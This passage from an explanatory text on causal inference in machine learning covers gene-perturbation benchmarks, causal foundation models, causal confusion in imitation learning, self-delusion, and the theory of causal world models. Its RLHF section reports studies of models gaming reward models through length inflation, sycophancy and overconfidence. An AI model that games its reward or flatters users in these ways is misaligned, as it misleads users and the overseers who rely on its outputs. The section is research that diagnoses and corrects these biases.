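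The kind of pretraining did matter. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave their linear model a description of each gene taken from one of the foundation models, it did little better than with random descriptions. When the descriptions came from a separate dataset of interventions, it consistently beat everything else. But this was an easier task, because those descriptions recorded what happened when biologists reduced the activity of the same genes in another experiment.

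Part of the argument about such benchmarks is over how to score a prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly used the distance between predicted and observed expression, the square root of the summed squared errors over the 1,000 most active genes. This measure can rank a model that has learned something real below a prediction of the average. Suppose each intervention raises a different set of 100 of the 1,000 genes by one unit. Predicting the average, 0.1 for every gene, gives a distance of √90 ≈ 9.5. A model that predicts a one-unit rise in 100 genes and gets 50 of them right, five times as many as by chance, has a larger distance, √100 = 10. Halving the model's predictions to allow for its errors would reduce its distance to √75 ≈ 8.7, which is smaller than the average's.

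This objection probably doesn't explain the results for pairs. The ranking was the same overall with other selections of genes and with a measure based on correlation, which doesn't depend on the size of the predictions. Also, for most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had switched on.

The baselines in earlier papers were part of the problem. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model that scGPT's developers used for comparison seems to have predicted no change for any new gene, and CPA was never designed for new genes. Several other benchmarks from the same period also found that deep models struggled to beat simple baselines. The Ahlmann-Eltze benchmark covers only four datasets, all from lines that the researchers describe as cancer cells, and it doesn't exclude experiments in which the target gene may not have been switched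 on or off as intended.

Two newer models from 2026, MapPFN and PerturbFFN, take different approaches. MapPFN trains on simulated biological systems and receives the results of some real interventions as input, while PerturbFFN first estimates a causal graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reports that both did well against baselines in the field but doesn't name the baselines, so it is unclear whether they would beat the additive baseline or the average.

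### Better predictors and better estimates of effects

Prediction is also a step in estimating a causal effect by adjustment. One common approach needs two predictors. The *propensity score* π(x) is the probability that someone with features x receives the treatment, and μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the expected outcomes with and without it. If A is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, the *doubly robust* estimate of the average effect is the mean over everyone of

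μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + A × (Y − μ₁(x)) / π(x) − (1 − A) × (Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − π(x))

The last two terms use the observed outcomes to correct errors in μ₁ and μ₀. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the propensity score or the outcome predictions are right.

Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested whether stronger predictors improve such estimates. They used TabPFN and Mitra, two networks pretrained on synthetic tables. A user gives the network a whole new table as input and gets predictions without any further training. In simulations with simple relationships, these networks did about as well as ordinary regression, which had the correct form by construction. With complicated relationships and 1,200 people, they did much better than anything else:

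| Predictor | Average bias, as a share of the true effect | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra | 3.2% | 94% |
| TabPFN | 6.0% | 93% |
| Best conventional ensemble | 12.2% | 69% |
| Random forest | 18.9% | 47% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 30.2% | 5% |

With larger samples, the conventional methods' intervals tended to miss the true effect more often, because they narrowed faster than the bias shrank. In a second set of simulations, based on real pregnancy records, TabPFN again had the lowest average error, and about half the bias of the next best method.

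These figures are for *cross-fitting*, in which the predictions for each person come from models fitted without that person's data. Without cross-fitting, TabPFN sometimes memorised who had received the treatment. In the pregnancy simulations, it separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly, but its estimates of the true propensity score were the worst of all the methods. The formula requires the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, whereas a network that has memorised who was treated gives a number close to 0 or 1.

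Better prediction did give better estimates of effects in these simulations, but Weckstein and colleagues designed every one so that the recorded features were enough to remove the confounding. In a real setting like the Facebook comparison, the table may not record shoppers' intentions, and a stronger predictor will then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The simulation study is also an early draft that has not been peer reviewed.

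### Models pretrained on simulated interventions

A *causal foundation model* goes further and outputs the effect itself. Stith and colleagues describe how developers train one:

1. Draw a random structural causal model and use it to generate a table of observational data.
2. Replace the treatment's equation with a constant, as do() requires, and compute the outcomes.
3. Give the network the observational table and train it to predict the result of the intervention.
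4. Repeat with a new causal model each time.

The network therefore learns from a very large number of interventions, all of them simulated. When a user then gives it a real observational table, it estimates the effect in a single pass.

This does not remove the limits of observational data. The umbrella records fit both a fork, where handing out umbrellas leaves the chance of a wet street at 0.355, and a chain, where it raises the chance to 0.76. If the training simulations contained the two systems equally often, the best average prediction would be about 0.56, which is wrong for both, and more records wouldn't improve it. CausalPFN, one such model, avoids this because its training simulations include only systems in which the recorded features are enough for adjustment. Its estimates provably approach the truth as the table grows if and only if the systems covered by its training allow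 a unique answer. The method still assumes no hidden confounding, but the assumption is built into the choice of simulations, where a user may overlook it.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these models with conventional methods on two versions of a well-known dataset about job training, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. The table gives the average relative error in the estimated average effect:

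| Method | 16,177 people | 2,675 people | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Weighting by the propensity score | 15% | 8% | not given |

CausalPFN was competitive with carefully tuned conventional methods and about a hundred times faster than the separate outcome models. Do-PFN and CausalFM recovered only a small part of the effect, and Stith and colleagues think these two models systematically shrink effects towards zero. A user who picked either would have concluded that the treatment did almost nothing. Stith and colleagues credit the first generation of these models with "top performance", but in their own test that description fits only CausalPFN. They develop a model of this kind themselves,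 though they have published the code and results.

The simulated outcomes in this benchmark depended only on recorded features, so it didn't test hidden confounding either. Other studies that Stith and colleagues review found that some models are biased, perhaps because their training simulations contained too little confounding. These studies also found that the models can err when the table includes a variable measured after the treatment, such as a fever the treatment caused.

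## Systems that learn from recorded behaviour and then act

A model trained to predict an expert's actions can also do the expert's job by taking the actions it predicts. This is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. It is ordinary supervised learning in which the features are what the expert could see at each moment and the target is what the expert did. The trained model is a *policy*, a function from observations to actions.

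In the recordings, the expert had a reason for each action, such as braking because a pedestrian stepped out. Once the policy is driving, its calculations replace the expert's reasoning as the mechanism that produces actions, so correlations that depended on the expert's reasons can disappear. The policy's actions also affect its later inputs, because braking slows the car and switches on a light.

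### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera in a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the video can reach a low loss by braking when the light is on, because drivers usually keep braking for many frames. When it drives the car, this network never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the view of the road, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

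The light is an effect of the previous action, which is correlated with the current one because the same pedestrian caused both. Suppose a driver brakes for one continuous stretch of 10 frames in every 100. The action changes only twice, so a policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 98% of frames correctly. A policy that responds to pedestrians but misjudges 5% of frames predicts 95% correctly. The copying policy would also score higher on held-out recordings, because the same driver made them, but it would never brake in traffic.

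De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this information, and every network had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But the networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when playing the game.

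Nobody had to plant the misleading feature in an earlier driving experiment, which Dequan Wang and others ran in the video game GTA V. One policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
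| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The past positions improved prediction but made the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, which seems a little too confident, because the spreads are wide and the policy's own mistakes may have produced histories unlike any in the recordings.

Their remedy is to learn by acting which features the expert used. They train one network with a random mask that hides some of the features, so that the same network contains a policy for every subset. They then choose a mask in one of two ways:

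- **Policy execution.** Run the network with different masks and record the total reward. A linear regression of reward on the mask estimates what each feature contributes, so nobody has to try all the subsets.
- **Expert queries.** Find the situations where different masks lead to the most different actions, and ask the expert what to do there.

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution closed most of the gap within tens of episodes and identified the true causes. Expert queries closed part of the gap and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Policy execution helped in all three Atari games, but expert queries did not help.

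The method works best when each feature is either a cause or a nuisance. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's features by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

Later methods need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, so its method needs only recordings for training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two simulated control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

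### Self-delusion

Covering the dashboard would not help if the expert acted on information missing from the recordings. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew, and then has to choose a box itself.

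Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, which is reasonable. The error comes when it predicts what is inside. If it conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, the prediction is

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

In the records, the chosen box always held the prize, so P(θ | a) is 1 for the chosen box. But the model's choice did not depend on θ and is therefore no evidence about it. Treating the choice as an intervention keeps the original probabilities of θ:

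P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

This is back-door adjustment with θ as the common cause. Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a *self-delusion*.

A false prediction does more harm when the model has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds that this arm is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies the odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3. After one pull, the probability that the chosen arm is the best changes as follows:

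| Result of the pull | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before pulling | 20% | 20% |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

With the first method, even a pull that pays nothing raises the model's odds that the arm is the best one, so the model can keep pulling a wrong arm. In one simulated run, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. The model settled on the best arm in one of the three runs with this method, while in all three runs with interventions it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs.

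In a language model, θ can stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues imagine a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have some basis for it, so text that names Maxwell normally continues as if he were the author, and the model goes on to repeat its own guess as fact. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the prompt already contains most of the relevant information.

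### Feedback that removes the error

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* for cases where an expert is available. The model chooses a box, and then the expert, who knows θ, reveals which box was right. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, but the model's own choice goes into its history. The model also learns to predict what it finds in the box it opened. Its own choices are right half the time, so the prediction with the lowest loss is now 1/2.

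Recordings alone can't provide this in general. If the model chooses box 2 and the recorded expert chose box 1, the recording doesn't show what would follow the model's choice. Filling in the rest from a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would bring the delusion back, because the prize was in box 2 that time. More recordings would have the same problem, so we also need assumptions about the hidden cause.

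The people who make the recordings can reduce the problem by randomising some of the expert's actions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) makes the expert act at random a fraction σ of the time. In small simulated coordination tasks, models trained on these recordings predicted the results of actions more accurately as σ rose, and their error under adversarial policies fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, those with a more accurate causal graph also predicted better, but only because a higher σ improved both, and the association disappeared among models trained with the same σ.

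In the two-box example, though, partial randomisation would reduce the delusion without removing it. If the expert chose at random in a fraction σ of the recordings, P(prize | a) would be 1 − σ/2, or 0.9 at σ = 0.2. To get 1/2, the learner would need a record of which choices were random. Random actions are also a poor option when the expert is driving in traffic.

The model can instead act and train on the results. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game and five are random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never had to retry, so a small transformer trained on their games predicted that the padlock would open after its own guesses too. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled, reduced the gap between predicted and true probabilities from 1.39 to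 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. The model still opened the padlock about as often, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3% before, because the training could not tell it the random settings.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In their game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and a first diamond followed by any heart loses. Among random players, a first heart leads to twice as many wins as a first diamond, because most players who start with a diamond later choose a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, even though it would always choose two more diamonds and win. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises to 1/2, 2/3, then 4/5,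 and approaches 1.

Larger language models depend on their own record in a similar way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. They wrote false answers into the models' earlier turns, and scored each turn only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of false answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct but still got worse when it contained errors. The writer's reliability may correspond to θ here, since text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

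Qwen3 models that generate intermediate reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, or that their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without such reasoning, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their work was not enough. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models can maintain a counter that only adds 1 at each turn under conditions where they fail to maintain the running sum.

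A model must recognise its own words before it can treat them differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of this recognition in models trained as assistants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made more confident predictions when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The base model, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no difference. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey did not test whether a model takes its own guess as evidence, so these results don't show that assistants avoid self-delusion. Greater confidence after its own text could even make a model's self-delusion worse.

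### Reward models and human preferences

In a game or a sum, the outcome can score a model's own attempts. For open-ended answers, developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. It gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

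Longer answers often contain more information, so people may prefer them, and a reward model can lower its loss by using length to predict those preferences. But the language model can change length directly, and adding words for their own sake doesn't make an answer more informative.

Optimisation can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Perfect training would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescale, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but people choose the longer one 60% of the time. Training would change the odds of the longer answer to 1.5^(1/β). The model would then write the longer answer 60% of the time with β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

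*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 result by Singhal and others, in which a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the apparent improvement from RLHF. GPT-4, a common judge in such evaluations, also gave longer answers higher ratings, so part of that improvement may not have been real.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with a rescaled reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

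Reward models can also learn to prefer short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was wordy and sometimes chose a short wrong answer.

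All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues correct such biases inside the reward model. For length, they average the model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove the component along that direction from every new answer's activation. The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with the user) or preferences for a particular model's writing style.

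*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preference data. If people reward agreement, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reward it too. The paper derives a correction and proves that it is optimal, but the proof assumes that the reward model is trained on unlimited data and that training can optimise the language model exactly.

### Causal corrections and their limits

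*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal corrections into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both by using a language model to write two kinds of training pair. In one, the language model improves or worsens a relevant property such as accuracy, and the reward model must score the better version higher. In the other, only irrelevant properties change, and the reward model must score both versions equally.

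These rewrites are interventions on the text, so they work only if they change one thing at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also uses rewrites to vary properties such as vagueness and jargon. Its instruction for making a vague answer more precise specifies about the same length, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of precision with the effect of length.

Other methods change the training objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty and reports less bias from sources including length and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. On existing answers to mathematics problems, this model's average reward barely changed with answer length (standard deviation 0.03 across length groups). It was also less sensitive to a sycophantic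 opening than a standard reward model was.

A test on existing answers can miss what happens after optimisation. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model using RLHF with a length penalty, which subtracted reward for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The language model had replaced one feature that the reward model scored highly with another.

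Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction to a reward from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the true quality of each answer is known. A method that removes the reward's dependence on length in those answers automatically passes the length test, but the optimised model will write different answers. They therefore recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in what those models write. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or lowering true quality.

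## Whether adaptable systems must learn causal structure

Cloned policies and reward models can fail when a system's own actions change the correlations it learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a system must learn causal structure, rather than rely on some other regularity, to keep working through a wide enough range of such changes.

### Regret and the range of changes

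An *agent* here is anything that makes a decision based on what it observes, including a classifier. Its *utility* is a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy available to it.

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a street is wet without seeing it, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. In the umbrella example, the street was wet 35.5% of the time. Always guessing "dry" scores 0.645 on average, and no other policy does better, so its regret is zero. Always guessing "wet" scores 0.355, so its regret is 0.29.

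The changes in the theorems are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples include setting a variable to a fixed value, adding 5 to it, and swapping yes and no. A *mixture* chooses among several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent is given the intervention or mixture that applies, but it can't retrain afterwards.

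Richens and Everitt prove three results, which hold for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study:

1. If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the mechanism of every variable upstream of the utility.
2. If its regret is never more than δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ. The model may omit weak causal links, but it never contains a false one.
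3. Conversely, a complete causal model is enough to find the optimal decision under every soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. An approximate model gives a regret that grows in proportion to its errors.

The variables "upstream" of an agent's utility include the clues it uses. Umbrellas don't affect the street, but if the agent bases its guess on them, they affect its utility through that guess.

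### Finding where the best decision switches

The proof of the first two results gives a method for working out the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an outsider knows how the agent earns utility but nothing about streets, and tells the agent that someone has handed out umbrellas. If the agent guesses "dry", the outsider learns only that P(wet | do(umbrella)) is at most one half.

To find the exact value, the outsider describes a mixture. With probability q someone hands out umbrellas, and with probability 1 − q someone hoses down the street instead. The street is then wet with probability

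0.355 × q + (1 − q)

This falls below one half when q passes 0.775, so an optimal agent guesses "wet" for smaller values of q and "dry" for larger ones. The outsider doesn't know the 0.355, but can try many values of q, see where the guess switches, and solve for it:

P(wet | do(umbrella)) = 1 − 1/(2q) = 1 − 1/1.55 ≈ 0.355

The same procedure for do(no umbrella) gives the same switch point, so umbrellas have no effect on the street. An agent that believed in the chain from umbrellas through rain to the wet street would switch elsewhere:

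| | After do(umbrella) | After do(no umbrella) |
|---|---|---|
| Fork: switch point | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Fork: implied P(wet) | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Chain: switch point | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Chain: implied P(wet) | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For the 0.66, the second intervention in the mixture dries the street because the best guess after do(umbrella) is already "wet". The fork and the chain fit the same records, so an agent trained only on those records could not determine which switch points were right. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Richens and Everitt show that one can almost always answer all of these questions from the optimal decisions under all these mixtures.

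With more variables, the method first finds the mechanisms of the variables that directly affect the utility, then those of their causal parents, and so on. At each step, the outsider fixes the other variables so that only one unknown probability affects the switch point.

Regret makes the switch point less precise, because a wrong guess does little harm when the two options are almost equally good. In the umbrella example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the outsider would infer that P(wet | do(umbrella)) lies between 0.28 and 0.41. That range is too wide to rule out a slight effect of umbrellas, but it easily rules out the chain.

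Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test shows that the method works when agents' decisions incur some regret, but it doesn't show that training produces such agents, because the simulation computed each agent's decisions from the true environment.

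### What the theorems leave open

The agent must adapt to interventions on every variable upstream of its utility, including those it can't observe. A system that faces fewer changes can do well with much less knowledge. Suppose an agent only encounters towns that hand out umbrellas to everyone or ban them. It can guess "dry" every time with zero regret, and we can't learn from its guesses how rain affects the street. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which adapt to a smaller set of changes still learn some causal relations, but their theorems don't establish which ones.

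The predictors in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks each had to work in only one held-out environment, not under arbitrary interventions. Their success with non-causal features is therefore consistent with the theorems.

The theorems also do not cover changes in how cases are selected into a dataset. Such a change is not an intervention on any of the variables, so an agent could satisfy the theorems' conditions and still fail when it occurs. The theorems also exclude tasks in which one policy is best in every environment, since an agent in such a task never has to adapt.

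The qualification "almost all" is needed for finely balanced cases. For example, suppose wind changes how much rainfall varies from day to day but not its average, and the agent's utility depends only on the average. No decision would then depend on the wind, so the decisions could not reveal the wind's influence on rainfall.

The agent has "learned" a causal model only in a weak sense. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means someone could compute the model from the policy. They don't show that the agent contains a separate causal graph or could use one for another task. A lookup table with the right decision for every mixture would also satisfy the theorem.

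The theorems also do not guarantee that training can produce such an agent. Suppose a model learns from records of a disease and a symptom, and must then adapt to changes in the symptom and in how common the disease is. It needs to know which causes which, but the records alone fit either direction. In principle, unlabelled data from a new environment could settle this. If the disease becomes more common and the symptom does too, the disease probably influences the symptom. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the prediction problem.

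### When nobody tells the agent what changed

An agent that achieves low regret without knowing which intervention occurred must also have learned a causal model, because it would do equally well if it were told the intervention and ignored it. But having a causal model doesn't guarantee low regret when the intervention is unknown. When a clinic records more fevers, even a doctor with a perfect causal model of influenza can't tell an outbreak from faulty thermometers.

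In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) study an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that it observes only in part and that may shift. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of a hidden state and a possible shift, and updates these probabilities after every observation. They prove that the expected value of acting well, as a function of these probabilities, keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. But the agent has to start with a set of possible shifts, which may not include the right one.

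Even unlimited observations may not identify the shift. In an example from the same paper, a fair coin starts to show heads three quarters of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both changes give the same results for a fair coin, but for a coin that originally showed heads 90% of the time, the first would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

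### Agents whose actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for an image classifier, whose label doesn't change the picture, but it fails for a self-driving car because braking changes the traffic behind it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must learn a causal model even when their decisions do affect these variables. They also extend the result to environments with several agents and to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

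A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), covers only optimal agents and uses the same switch points. In its worked example, an action influences X, which may influence Y. When X is 0, the agent's best decision switches at q = 5/7, which implies a 70% chance that Y is 0. That chance falls to 10% when X is 1, so X is a cause of Y.

The algorithm in this version requires as input a list of the variables that the action directly affects, and it doesn't recover their mechanisms. For a robust driving agent, it could recover how traffic lights affect other drivers, but not how the brake affects the car's speed.

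*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in one environment, rather than agents that adapt to many environments. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change. A *goal* is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

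Such an agent's choices determine a *world model*, an estimate of the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to another. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses the agent's choice between two options. Suppose a robot must push a door 100 times and may aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the better aim switches near k = 30, so the robot's choices reveal the probability.

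The formula gives these bounds for a common and a rare transition:

| Longest goal | Failure rate | Maximum error when P = 0.5 | Maximum error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 10% | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 steps | 10% | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 101 steps | 90% | 0.22 | 0.044 |

An agent that usually fails at long goals must still know a fair amount about common transitions. For rare transitions, the error the theorem allows is larger than the transition's probability, so an agent can be competent at all these goals without knowing that a rare event is possible. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on trained agents. The recovered model's average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length of the goals the agent had mastered, and the method worked even for agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions.

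The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, its choices don't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the main result to partially observed environments, provided that the agent can restart from the beginning.

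This world model is causal in a narrower sense than in the 2024 theorems. It predicts the effects of the agent's own actions under fixed rules, but not what would happen if someone changed another mechanism. For example, a delivery robot's model could predict where every turn leads without predicting which streets would flood if a drain were blocked.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

The theorems apply only to systems that already adapt well. Tests on trained networks can show whether accurate prediction leads to causal knowledge in practice.

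In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the motion of planets. They had in mind the comparison between Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton, whose law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

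The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it further on a small dataset for a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its force predictions were poor.

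Vafa and colleagues also ran a larger version of the test, with 10,000 solar systems. They used *symbolic regression*, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions followed. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

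However, the comparison model had an advantage, because the transformer was given only positions. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet does. Even a network that had learned gravitation perfectly might therefore have been unable to work out the force in an unfamiliar solar system. This could explain some of the error, but probably not why three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

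The result is also compatible with the theorems of Richens and Everitt. The network only had to predict undisturbed orbits, for which Kepler's ellipses are enough. It did not have to adapt when a sun's mass changed or a planet received a push.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal next moves. The researchers then fine-tuned them on small datasets in which each board position had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board position should predict the same label for two games that reach the same position, and tend to predict different labels for different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. Without pretraining, it scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other kinds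 of network, pretraining raised the first score and lowered the second.

The networks seem to have grouped positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Grouping positions this way is enough for predicting legal moves, although two boards with the same legal moves may favour different players.

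An earlier study of Othello by Li and others (2022), which Richens and Everitt discuss as evidence of a learned world model, had a more positive result. The researchers could read the board from a network's internal activations, and when they changed the activations that encoded it, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a network may use a representation of the board for the task it was trained on but fail to use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

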